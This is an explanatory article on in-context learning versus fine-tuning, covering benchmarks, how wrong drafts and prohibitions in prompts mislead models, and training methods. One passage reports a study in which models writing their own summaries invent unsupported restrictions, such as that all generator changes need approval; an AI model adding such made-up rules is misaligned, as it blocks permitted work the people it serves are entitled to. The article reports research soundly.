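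Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which measures improvement over six sequences of tasks, also gives some support to simple methods. Three of the top four systems, out of 12, were labelled "ICL", for in-context learning. Their lead is small, since the top four's average rewards ranged from 0.183 to 0.196.

Many regulations refer to published categories, as the hidden rules here did. Suppose Northfield bans plastic window frames in its conservation areas, and the officer rejects drawings for a house in Mill Lane and then one in Church Street. An assistant that behaves like GPT-6-Luna will store the two street names rather than the category. A standing instruction that objections usually follow from a published category, such as a conservation area, would help it in the same way the convention did.

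### When the rulebook is already in the context

Even if the memory returns every relevant rule, the model may not follow them all. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks based on 500 documents or collections of material. Experts wrote or adapted the material so that models couldn't know it from training. The material includes the laws of invented countries, product manuals and the rules of new games. Each prompt contained everything the model needed for the task.

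Ten leading models of the time solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. Without the material, the success rate was below 1 per cent, so the models did learn something from the context.

An answer passed only if it satisfied every item on a checklist, and the average checklist had 16.6 items. If a model had a 92 per cent chance of meeting each item independently, it would meet all of them only about 25 per cent of the time (0.92^16.6). GPT-5.1 may therefore have got most details right despite its low score. For a regulation, that may not be enough, since a site plan that breaks one rule out of sixteen is still illegal.

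Models did better when they had to find and apply explicit provisions. Every model solved more than 29 per cent of the legal and regulatory tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40 per cent. Tasks that required a legal judgement about a complicated situation were harder. Tasks that required the model to work out a law from data were harder still, and models solved an average of about 11 per cent of them.

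Missing information does not explain the failures. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined in CL-bench to the task or its context, most of them to explicit statements. Twelve existing methods brought only limited gains over putting the full context in the prompt. Dou and colleagues found that models ignored something in the context in 55 to 66 per cent of their failed answers, depending on the model, and misapplied something in at least 60 per cent, with many answers containing both errors.

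One task involved the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. A user wanted to send hazardous material in gusting wind and demanded a command that would bypass the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused because the manual contained no such command. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the airspace clearance request that the manual required, and didn't specify the drone or the destination.

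These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Tencent, whose researchers helped build CL-bench, reported "solid gains" in context learning for its Hy3 preview model in April 2026. But even GPT-6 Astra failed almost a third of one set of ICLWorld computer tasks when the rule was in its prompt.

Models scored lower on longer contexts in CL-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 percentage points lower on inputs of over 120,000 tokens than on those of under 15,000. The longer inputs may also have had harder tasks, so length may not be the whole cause. Still, the result is a reason for the assistant's memory to return the few rules that govern a plot in Northfield instead of the town's entire planning code.

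## How failed attempts and prohibitions in the prompt mislead the model

Accurate feedback can still make the model's next answer worse. Suppose the voltage assistant proposes 10 megawatts, the simulator reports 1.07 at the far bus, and the operator adds "do not use 10 megawatts". The failed proposal stays in the context, where the model may imitate its reasoning. It may also keep every retry close to 10. The operator's warning repeats the forbidden figure, which can make the model more likely to produce it. These effects have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another.

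### Errors that carry over from a failed draft

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, measured how much a wrong draft in the prompt hurts a model's answers. They tested 11 models on eight tasks: four mathematics competitions, two sets of exam questions, a test of code reasoning and the Game of 24. They kept only problems that strong open models had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model answered every problem 16 times from scratch and 16 times after reading a wrong draft that it was told to check first.

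One wrong draft in the prompt typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and some small models lost far more. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, fell from 51.9 to 17.5 per cent. When this model repeatedly revised its own answers without outside feedback, its accuracy declined from round to round, whereas the accuracy of a majority vote among independent answers improved.

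The drafts misled stronger models less. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were tested only on mathematics, lost less than 3 points on average. But the drafts came from weaker models, so neither was tested on the kind of errors it makes itself, and Gemini 3 Pro had little room to show a change because it already solved over 90 per cent of each set. Both models date from 2025, and the study includes none of their successors.

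Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to see what the models took from the drafts, because any solution can be drawn as a tree with the four numbers as leaves and the operations joining them. The *tree edit distance* between two solutions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. For example, with the numbers 1, 2, 5 and 8, one wrong draft is (8 − 2) × (5 + 1), which makes 36. The solution (8 − 2) × (5 − 1) is one edit away because only the plus sign changes, while another solution, 8 × (5 − 2) × 1, is several edits away.

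Models gave answers closer to a wrong draft after reading it than when they answered without it. This also happened when the researchers removed a sentence that allowed the models to reuse sound ideas. Closeness to the draft is evidence of copying, but it doesn't show that an answer is wrong, since a close answer can be correct, as in the example.

In the voltage example, the assistant may have proposed 10 megawatts because it took the near-end voltage as 1.00 instead of 1.02 and so calculated exactly 1.05 at the far end. After the rejection, it might reduce the output to 9 megawatts but keep the wrong near-end voltage. It would then calculate 1.045 at the far end, but the simulator would report about 1.06.

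#### Labelling the draft as wrong

Cheng and colleagues also told six models several times in the same prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect. The table shows accuracy on 653 Game of 24 puzzles.

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% |
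| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% |

On average, the label recovered about 60 per cent of the loss, so outside feedback helped in this game. But on ten AIME problems, gpt-oss-120b scored 66 per cent with no draft, 44 per cent with an unlabelled draft and 25 per cent with a labelled one. Across all eight tasks, accuracy was lower with a labelled draft than with no draft in 42 of 48 comparisons. Five of the six exceptions came from one multiple-choice test, probably because ruling out an option makes the right one easier to find.

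Labelling a draft as wrong leaves its faulty steps in the context without identifying them. A model may follow those steps even when it recognises the error. When gpt-oss-20b had correctly judged the draft wrong, its accuracy in mathematics was still 9 to 24 points lower than with no draft, while the two Nemotron models did better with the draft than without it. Cheng and colleagues did not test feedback that pointed to the faulty step, so naming the violation might work better than their label.

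### Fewer different answers

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which nobody corrects the model. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the conversation shows the assistant giving the same wrong answer several times while the user repeats the question. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks.

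On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of the three commercial models fell by an average of 37 per cent after repeated wrong answers and 39 per cent after a wrong suggestion. On programming problems that each model had already failed once, it fell by 36 and 45 per cent respectively. In three of the open models, accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 10 to 42 per cent after one wrong answer and by 24 to 62 per cent after five.

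The models often repeated the planted error. On a science test with four options, the researchers picked one of the three wrong options at random to plant, so by chance it would make up a third of a model's wrong choices. After five repetitions, it made up 65 to 94 per cent of the open models' wrong choices.

Answers also became less varied, even when the earlier answer was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 13 different programs in 50 attempts at one problem, but after seeing a correct solution five times in the conversation, it wrote the same program all 50 times. On one set of open-ended questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average fell from 49 different replies in 50 attempts to 8 after it saw a sample reply five times. The effect differed greatly between models, and GPT-4.1's average fell only from 48 to 46.

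This loss of variety makes retries less useful. If each proposal has an independent 30 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵), but it stays at 30 per cent if the last four repeat the first. A voltage assistant that tries 10, 9.9 and 9.8 megawatts tests almost the same design three times.

The narrowing also occurs when the model receives feedback. Verma found that small programming models wrote nearly the same program again in 33 to 68 per cent of retries when the prompt included the failed program, and in 2 to 14 per cent when it didn't. Adding solved examples from other tasks made no measurable difference to accuracy, so the length of the prompt does not explain why including failed programs lowered it. Accuracy fell least for the models with the best first attempts, probably because their failed programs were closer to a solution.

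Both of the larger studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues asked the model to check the draft, and its score on their mathematics tests fell by only about 3 points on average. Nam and colleagues repeated the wrong answer without asking for a check, and limited the model's reasoning to 2,048 tokens. The tasks also differed, and neither study shows which difference matters. Nam and colleagues' results therefore apply best to a long conversation in which the operator keeps asking for settings without running the simulator.

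As a remedy, they trained three small models by reinforcement learning on prompts with planted errors, which changes the weights. When the tests also contained planted errors, accuracy was on average 43 to 60 per cent higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the logical reasoning tests, and the training did not reliably help models correct their own mistakes over several turns.

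### Forbidding a word

A prohibition usually has to mention what it forbids. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested the consequences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Each of 2,500 prompts had one natural answer of a single word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. Rana first measured P₀, the probability that the model would give this word when nothing forbade it. Rana then added an instruction not to use the word and drew 16 answers per prompt. The probability of a violation followed

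P(violation) ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 P₀))

which is 5 per cent when P₀ is 0, 17 per cent when it is 0.5 and 45 per cent when it is 1. The curve describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around it.

The prohibition raised the banned word's probability in only about 16 per cent of all prompts. It did so in 27 per cent of the prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the rule, and in 13 per cent of the others. Most violations happened because the prohibition lowered the probability too little. Where P₀ was at least 0.8, the model broke the prohibition 44 per cent of the time, but without the prohibition it would have used the word in most answers.

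Prohibiting a word backfired most clearly when the model would seldom have used the word otherwise. In 1,004 prompts, the word's probability without the prohibition (P₀) was below 0.2. The model still used the word in 62 of these, and in those 62 the prohibition had raised the word's probability by 0.41 on average.

The test was also unusually hard to pass because the model had to answer in one word, and for many prompts the prohibited word was the only correct one. Some violations may therefore have occurred because the model gave the correct answer rather than obeying the prohibition. The voltage assistant has many permitted values, but it could still fail in a similar way if 10 megawatts were the generator's rated output and therefore the obvious figure to propose.

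#### Where suppression fails inside the network

Qwen2.5-7B computes each token in 28 successive layers. Rana estimated which word the model would have produced if it had stopped after each layer. The forbidden word had almost no probability until the last six layers, whether or not the model went on to obey. Over those six layers, its probability first rose in both cases, then fell when the model obeyed and kept rising when it didn't.

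Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes the information that attention brings in. Rana measured both parts' contributions in logits, where one extra logit multiplies a word's odds by about 2.7. For words with high P₀, the final feed-forward part added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word when the model broke the prohibition and 9.7 when it obeyed, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively.

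To test whether the late layers caused the difference, Rana replaced their activity with activity from a run without the prohibition. When the model had obeyed, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, so the late layers had been suppressing the word. When it had not obeyed, the replacement lowered the probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had primed the word. In both groups, the model nearly always attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not", so this pattern can't explain the violations. Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the paper's first version, published in January 2026.

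#### Other models

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a forbidden concept remains detectable inside a model, though less clearly than one the prompt only mentions. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that priming appeared immediately after a prohibition and grew stronger when longer or related text followed. Several pages of simulator output about a generator could therefore weaken an earlier warning about it.

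Plain prohibitions can still work well. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo in Italian, where a player describes a word without using any of the related words on a list. Listing the forbidden words in the prompt raised Gemma-3-4B's share of valid descriptions from 34.0 to 91.2 per cent. With the list, gpt-oss-20b gave valid descriptions 72.2 per cent of the time without reasoning and 97.4 per cent with reasoning. Models that reason before answering may therefore have much less trouble with prohibitions than the one Rana tested.

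Some newer models still follow prohibitions less often than direct instructions. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested instruction files for programming agents and found a significant difference for Claude Sonnet 5, and for gpt-oss-120b in one agent program.

### Restarting or cleaning the context

The simplest way to remove a misleading attempt is to restart from the original prompt. Cheng and colleagues also tried two ways of cleaning a wrong draft. The model either revised the draft before using it, or planned its own approach without the draft and then kept only the draft's steps that looked correct and useful. The table shows accuracy averaged over six open models.

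| What the model saw | Harvard–MIT mathematics, 2025 | Science questions | Code reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 59% | 55% | 69% |
| Wrong draft | 43% | 33% | 51% |
| Wrong draft, revised | 59% | 36% | 62% |
| Wrong draft, filtered | 58% | 54% | 61% |

Cleaning the draft usually helped, but on average it never clearly beat having no draft, and it at least doubled the computation. If a failed attempt contains nothing worth keeping, starting fresh is better. But it also discards the verifier's report, which was valuable in the circuit-design tests, where fresh attempts seldom passed.

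A fresh start also needs some randomness. Gumaan ran a very small agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that always picked the most probable token. When the program deleted failed tool calls from the context, the share of failures that exactly repeated an earlier one rose from 31 to 80 per cent, because the same context produced the same call.

The program can keep the diagnosis without the example by replacing the failed attempt with a short description, such as "attempt 1 failed: an argument was badly formatted". In six small models, this replacement removed 76 per cent of the extra pull towards the failed call. The program already has the error type, so it doesn't need to query the model again. In the agent's own runs, exact repeats fell from 31 to 16 per cent, but with only 24 tasks the fall could be due to chance, and the agent did not solve more tasks.

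Telling the agent not to repeat failed calls had no clear effect on how often it repeated them. The agent did solve 58 per cent of the tasks instead of 42, but Gumaan could not identify why. Blocking calls that exactly matched the text of a failed call cut repeats to 8 per cent and did not change the number of tasks solved. If the voltage assistant had failed with 10 megawatts, such a block would stop it from trying 10 again but would still allow 10.1.

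Model-written summaries carry other risks. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) examined agents that continued a task from a summary and failed. These agents repeated finished work 18 percentage points more often when the summary had left out something critical, and acted without checking 10 points more often when it had distorted a constraint or goal. These are correlations, but they are another reason to keep limits and measured values outside the summary, in their own block.

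A summary can also contain a rule that nobody made. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found an unsupported restriction in 5.0 per cent of the summaries that two small models wrote for themselves. Many of these restrictions came from a vague sentence in the prompt, "Some actions need approval." Replacing that sentence with an accurate one reduced the share to 1.8 per cent. An assistant that sees one generator fail could similarly record that all changes to generators need approval.

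### Stating the rule positively

Instead of forbidding 10 megawatts, the operator can write "keep the voltage at every bus between 0.95 and 1.05" or "choose an output of at most 6 megawatts". Rana recommends avoiding the forbidden word but did not test any alternative wording. The best evidence for positive wording is the comparison in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*. In the same paper, Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0 per cent of unconditional instructions and 64.2 per cent of conditional ones. A program that already has the town's name can therefore leave out "if the plot is in Northfield" and insert only "keep every building 3 metres from every boundary".

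Positive wording, like any named rule, requires someone to know what is allowed. The voltage range also applies to other networks, but the model has to do the calculation. The 6-megawatt limit is easy to follow but becomes wrong when the line or the load changes. Some rules also have no short positive form. If Northfield bans plastic window frames, "use timber frames" needlessly excludes aluminium.

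When a ban must be strict, a program can enforce it. Candussio and colleagues blocked forbidden and related words while Gemma-3-4B was writing, and 98.5 per cent of its descriptions were valid, compared with 91.2 per cent with the prompt alone. This method requires control over how the model picks its tokens, and it sometimes blocks harmless words that share a stem with a forbidden one. It also can't enforce a voltage limit, because whether a number is allowed depends on the rest of the electrical network.

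## How this differs from updating the weights, and when to train instead

If an assistant keeps breaking a rule that its prompt states clearly, its developer can fine-tune the model instead of adding more feedback. The model can then follow the rule without a reminder in the prompt. But training can make the model apply the rule to cases the rule doesn't cover, and the model may be unable to state a rule it learned this way.

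### How a context acts like a change to the weights

Most language models are transformers, built from a stack of blocks. In each block, attention passes its output to a feed-forward network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Dherin and colleagues proved that, for any single token, some change to W would have exactly the same effect on the block's output as the context does.

Let x be the current token, A(C, x) the list of numbers that attention produces for it with the context C, and A(x) the list it produces without the context. The context contributes the difference

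δ = A(C, x) − A(x)

and the change to W that replaces it is

ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the fraction cancels when the changed matrix multiplies A(x):

(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W δ = W A(C, x)

The right-hand side is what W produces when the context is present, so the rest of the feed-forward network gives the same result too.

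Suppose attention produces (2, 0) without the planning officer's note and (2, 1) with it, and W has the rows (1, 3) and (0, 2). With the note, W turns (2, 1) into (5, 2). The formula gives a ΔW with the rows (1.5, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to W gives the rows (2.5, 3) and (1, 2), and this matrix turns (2, 0) into (5, 2) without the note.

Every row of ΔW is a multiple of the same row, so ΔW has rank 1. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning, also adds low-rank matrices, but it stores them and uses the same ones for every token, whereas ΔW depends on x and changes with each token.

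The formula assumes that A(x) is not zero, that the feed-forward network begins with a matrix multiplication, and that the block has no skip connection, a path that carries the attention output around the feed-forward network. Real transformers have skip connections, so an exact match also requires adding δ to the constants at the end of the block. In a stack of blocks, each block needs its own pair of changes.

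Many current models have no such constants. For these models, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues changed the scale of the block's output instead (*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, 2025). They removed the prompt from Gemma 3, an open Google model, and recalculated the weight changes for every token. The altered model scored possible next tokens almost exactly as the original model did with the prompt.

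This equivalence holds for any context, including nonsense, and even for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that a model has learned a constraint. A model running normally never calculates ΔW. Dherin and colleagues also rewrote the successive changes from each added part of the context as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any series of added changes can be written that way. Their experiment is better evidence of a link with training. They used small transformers that predict numbers from worked examples, and compared the effect of a context with that of fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions, but this task is far simpler than applying a planning code.

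### Storing a prompt in the weights

Since ΔW changes with every token, no single matrix can exactly replace the officer's note. As an approximation, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, calculated the changes over a set of examples and stored the single change to each block that fitted them most closely. The table compares the accuracy of a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights when the information was in its prompt and when it was only in the stored change.

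| Task | Information in the prompt | Information in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Recalling 4 invented facts | 100% | 100% |
| Recalling 32 invented facts | 100% | 91% |

The stored change worked well for simple tasks and short lists of facts. But accuracy fell considerably when questions about the invented facts had a different form from those used to calculate the change. The model retained the facts but applied them to new forms of question less well than it would have if they had been in the prompt. An external memory avoids this loss because it puts the original text back into the context.

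### Two comparisons with the same material

Ordinary fine-tuning uses gradient steps instead of this formula. To find out which route generalises better, researchers have to give both the same material.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The researchers either fine-tuned the model on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its context, then asked it about unstated consequences of those facts. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the context, because the model did worse with more text.

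One set described fictional celebrities. In training, the name of each tested celebrity, such as Daphne Barrington, always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked for the name. With the facts in the prompt, the model was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing among the four options would have been right 25 per cent of the time. It always chose a name that had appeared after a description elsewhere in the training data.

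The context also had an advantage in the other tests, but its size varied. It was smaller when the model had to reverse comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and large on syllogisms, where the model had to combine two statements. Another test used a network of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words for all of them. The context helped with reversals and syllogisms there too, but brought almost no gain when training had given only one fact about a category.

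Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having the model read the facts in context and write down what followed from them, then training it on the facts and these inferences. Fine-tuning on both often matched or beat in-context learning. For the site-plan assistant, the inferences might include "a shed 2.9 metres from the northern boundary is illegal" and "a garage exactly 3 metres away is allowed".

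Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, where Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught artificial languages to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. A grammar generated strings of symbols, and the models saw between 1 and 1,024 of them, with no instructions. The test compared new valid strings with versions that contained one error. A model's score was the probability that it assigned a higher likelihood to a random valid string than to a random faulty one, so 0.5 meant guessing and 1 was perfect.

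With enough examples, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With the same number of examples, most models did better with fine-tuning than in context, and the gap widened as examples were added. A few, including Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, did nearly as well in context. In-context learning depended much more on the model and the symbols. With up to 32 examples, average in-context scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 models to 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models. Scores were lowest when the language used tokens that were rare in the model's original training data.

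Fine-tuning lost its advantage over learning from the prompt when Ghosh and colleagues changed between one and five grammar rules after the models had learned the original language. The two methods then performed about equally, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

#### Why the results are compatible

The two studies tested different kinds of generalisation. In the first, the model had to use a stated fact in a new way, such as starting from the description instead of the name. With the fact in the context, it could apply its existing ability to reason about text. Fine-tuning made the original sentences more likely, which doesn't necessarily make the reversed sentence more likely. In the second, the models had to learn a statistical pattern from many examples, with no stated fact to reason from, and recognise more strings of the same kind. This is close to what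 training on predictions does directly.

The models also differed. Lampinen and colleagues used one already trained to follow instructions, while Ghosh and colleagues used smaller models without that training. Both studies measured the probabilities models gave to ready-made answers, so neither tested whether a model would produce a legal design.

The 3-metre setback is like the facts about celebrities because it fits in one sentence, and the assistant has to apply it to sheds, corner plots and other cases nobody listed. A feel for which generator settings keep a particular network stable is more like the grammar, because an engineer may have thousands of examples but no short rule that covers them.

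### Training a model to avoid five ingredients

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) examined what happens when a prohibition exists only in the weights. It used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar, then tested the model on 100 new dishes.

One version of the model learned by imitation. The untrained model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program replaced the banned ingredients with substitutes such as olive oil, and the model trained on the corrected recipes. The prompts never mentioned a ban. Another version learned from a reward equal to the share of the five banned ingredients missing from each recipe. A third version was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out when the prompt asked what the model itself would use, and for including them when it asked what a chef would use.

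| Test | Untrained | Imitation | Reward | Reward that depends on the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked what it would use, lists none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% | 3% |
| Asked what a professional chef would use, lists at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% | 91% |
| Asked what it would avoid that a traditional chef would use, number of banned ingredients named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Told that it has been trained to avoid some ingredients, names at least one | 65% | 19% | 19% | 65% |

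Models trained by imitation or with the simple reward avoided the banned ingredients in new dishes, but they usually also left them out when describing another cook's recipe, where the ban didn't apply. The simple reward caused more of this than imitation did. Agarwal's explanation is that the corrected recipes still contained a lot of ordinary cooking knowledge, whereas the reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients. A site-plan assistant trained the same way on Northfield's plans might tell a user that every town requires 3 metres.

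The third row is harder to interpret. The untrained model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 came from ingredients it happened to mention. Most dishes could not score a perfect 5, because few traditional recipes contain all five ingredients. Still, a model that could report its ban should have named more of the ingredients than the untrained model, but the models trained to comply named fewer.

Two attempted remedies failed. The first was a reward that depended on the question. The two goals conflicted during training, and the model ended up including the banned ingredients almost everywhere. For the second, Agarwal added to the imitation data 20 examples in which the model correctly listed its five banned ingredients. The score in the third row stayed at 0.16, and compliance fell from 90 to 78 per cent.

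Agarwal argues that the model could still use information about the ban, because its answers about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8 per cent of the time. A predictor based only on how often each ingredient appeared would have matched them 77.4 per cent of the time. But the model in that test left garlic out of only 19 per cent of recipes, which is hard to reconcile with a model that avoids all five ingredients in 90 per cent of dishes, so the result is weak evidence about the models that had learned to comply.

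These results all come from one fairly small model and one wording of each question. Agarwal did not test the same model with the ban in its prompt, so the experiment can't show that the ban would have spread less from a prompt. But the model can quote a ban written in its prompt, and an auditor can read it.

### Overgeneralised feedback in 2024

An earlier study, *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), found that both prompting and fine-tuning can lead a model to apply feedback in situations where it shouldn't. The study compared prompting with several kinds of fine-tuning on Mistral-7B, a small open model. It used 100 pieces of feedback that applied only in some situations, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss".

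Their own method, C3PO, starts from one sentence of feedback. GPT-4 writes requests that the feedback applies to and others that seem related but aren't covered. For feedback about answering Python programming questions with code alone, one such near miss was "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" The model answers the requests that the feedback covers, then revises those answers to follow the feedback. Training makes the revised answers more likely than the first ones. It also keeps the model close to its original answers on near misses and unrelated requests.

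The first score in the table measures how much better each version followed the feedback than the original model did in cases where it applied, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much behaviour changed where the feedback did not apply, so 0 is ideal.

| Method | Improvement where the feedback applied | Change where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
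| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| The same, with near misses and unrelated requests | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Preference training on covered requests only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where it applied, but it also changed many answers where it didn't, even though the prompt included an instruction to apply it selectively. With C3PO, the model followed the feedback somewhat less where it applied, but its other answers changed much less. The large difference between the last two rows comes from the near misses and unrelated requests, which C3PO included and the other preference training did not.

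GPT-4 did most of the scoring, and newer models may be better at judging when feedback applies, but the lesson for training data is still useful. Someone who fine-tunes a site-plan assistant on Northfield's 3-metre rule should also train it to correctly handle plots from towns with other rules and general questions about setbacks. Such examples might have helped in the recipe experiment. Agarwal's question-dependent reward included cases outside the ban, but it gave the model only a score, whereas C3PO showed the model the answers to preserve.

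### Training the ability to use feedback

A builder can also train a model to use feedback better in general, while keeping the specific rules in the context. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) first measured how much room models had to improve at this. They gave three Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 hard problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. After each wrong answer, a teacher model with access to private information, such as the solution, gave a hint that didn't reveal the answer.

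Even after several hints, the models failed to solve many problems. Larger models generally gained more, and GPT-5 gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a mathematics test where both started at about the same level. A problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so extra tries may explain part of these gains. All four models date from 2025.

The researchers then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash by reinforcement learning on such conversations, using only mathematics problems. The model received a reward if it reached the right answer within the allowed number of turns. On a separate mathematics test with a teacher, it almost matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also got better at using feedback in other subjects, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers barely helped.

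| Task, with a teacher | Before training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (puzzles about languages) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

Two-thirds of the total gain came from Linguini. The model trained on conversations beat both alternatives on seven of ten further tasks that had no teacher. Its maze navigation score rose from 75.0 to 87.5, but its code editing score fell from 21.3 to 18.7. Klissarov and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

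They suggest that training increased the model's "in-context plasticity", its readiness to change an answer given new information. In one conversation, the untrained model repeated its wrong formula twice despite precise corrections, the second time without any reasoning. The trained model used the hints to try different approaches and eventually solved the problem. A few conversations can't establish the cause, but the repair experiments showed similar repetition.

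In another version, the model also learned to predict the teacher's comments. It could then criticise its own answers, and it improved more this way than with a teacher who knew the solution.

A model that readily accepts corrections might also accept wrong ones. Klissarov and colleagues raise this concern about sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) but leave it to future work. Their training also doesn't make individual corrections carry over between sessions.

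#### CORGI

An earlier method, CORGI, applied the same idea to constraints that a program can check. *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape* (Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson, 2025) used CORGI to train two small Llama models on five writing tasks, such as completing a sentence in exactly four words. A program commented on each attempt, and the reward was the best score in the conversation.

They then tested the models on four unfamiliar tasks, including dividing students into groups that respected their preferences. With up to ten attempts, Llama 2 passed 55.4 per cent of the tests before training and 58.5 per cent after. Llama 3, with up to 20 attempts, rose only from 84.2 to 85.2 per cent. Training with a reward but no comments did not improve either model here, so the small gains probably came from practice at using comments. Training with feedback about one constraint can therefore help a model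 use feedback about another. The benefit was smaller than on the tasks used in training, where Llama 2 rose from 68.8 to 74.6 per cent.

### Fine-tuning for a power network

Electricity companies sometimes switch off power lines in dangerous weather to reduce the risk of wildfire. Operators may then switch off a few more lines to avoid overloads and keep more customers supplied. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, Chehade and Zhu (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to choose up to three of these additional lines on a simulated network with 118 buses.

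Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the choices of an optimisation program that solved a simplified version of the problem, ignoring voltage. The researchers divided 200 scenarios between training and testing. The model then proposed several plans for each scenario, and a full simulation measured the resulting voltages. The second stage trained the model on 440 pairs of plans to prefer the plan with better voltages in each pair.

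Before fine-tuning, the power-flow simulation failed to find a solution for half of the model's plans, but after either stage of fine-tuning it failed for less than 10 per cent. The second stage also improved the typical voltage in scenarios where every trained method gave a workable plan, though some plans still had large voltage deviations.

The untrained model received neither solved examples nor feedback from the simulator, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning beats in-context learning. Its prompt also listed the available lines but left out numerical data such as their capacities, without which no engineer could have calculated the flows. Training supplied some of the missing information through examples from the same network, much as the corrections in the fixed maze showed the model where the walls were. The study did not test another network.

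A small conventional neural network trained on the same scenarios had the lowest failure rate, although it sometimes made costly choices. A language model may still be worth using if operators need to describe situations in words, but a narrow numerical task may not need one.

### Comparing the costs

Fine-tuning costs money mainly before the model goes into service, while in-context learning adds a little to every request. If training costs F, the feedback adds k tokens to each prompt, and each of those tokens costs p, training becomes cheaper after

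F / (k × p)

requests. Chehade and Zhu used about 2.1 million tokens in their two training stages. Suppose that the alternative were a prompt with 2,000 extra tokens of rules and corrections, and that a training token cost ten times as much as a prompt token. Training would then become cheaper after roughly 10,000 requests. Many providers charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next, which would raise that number.

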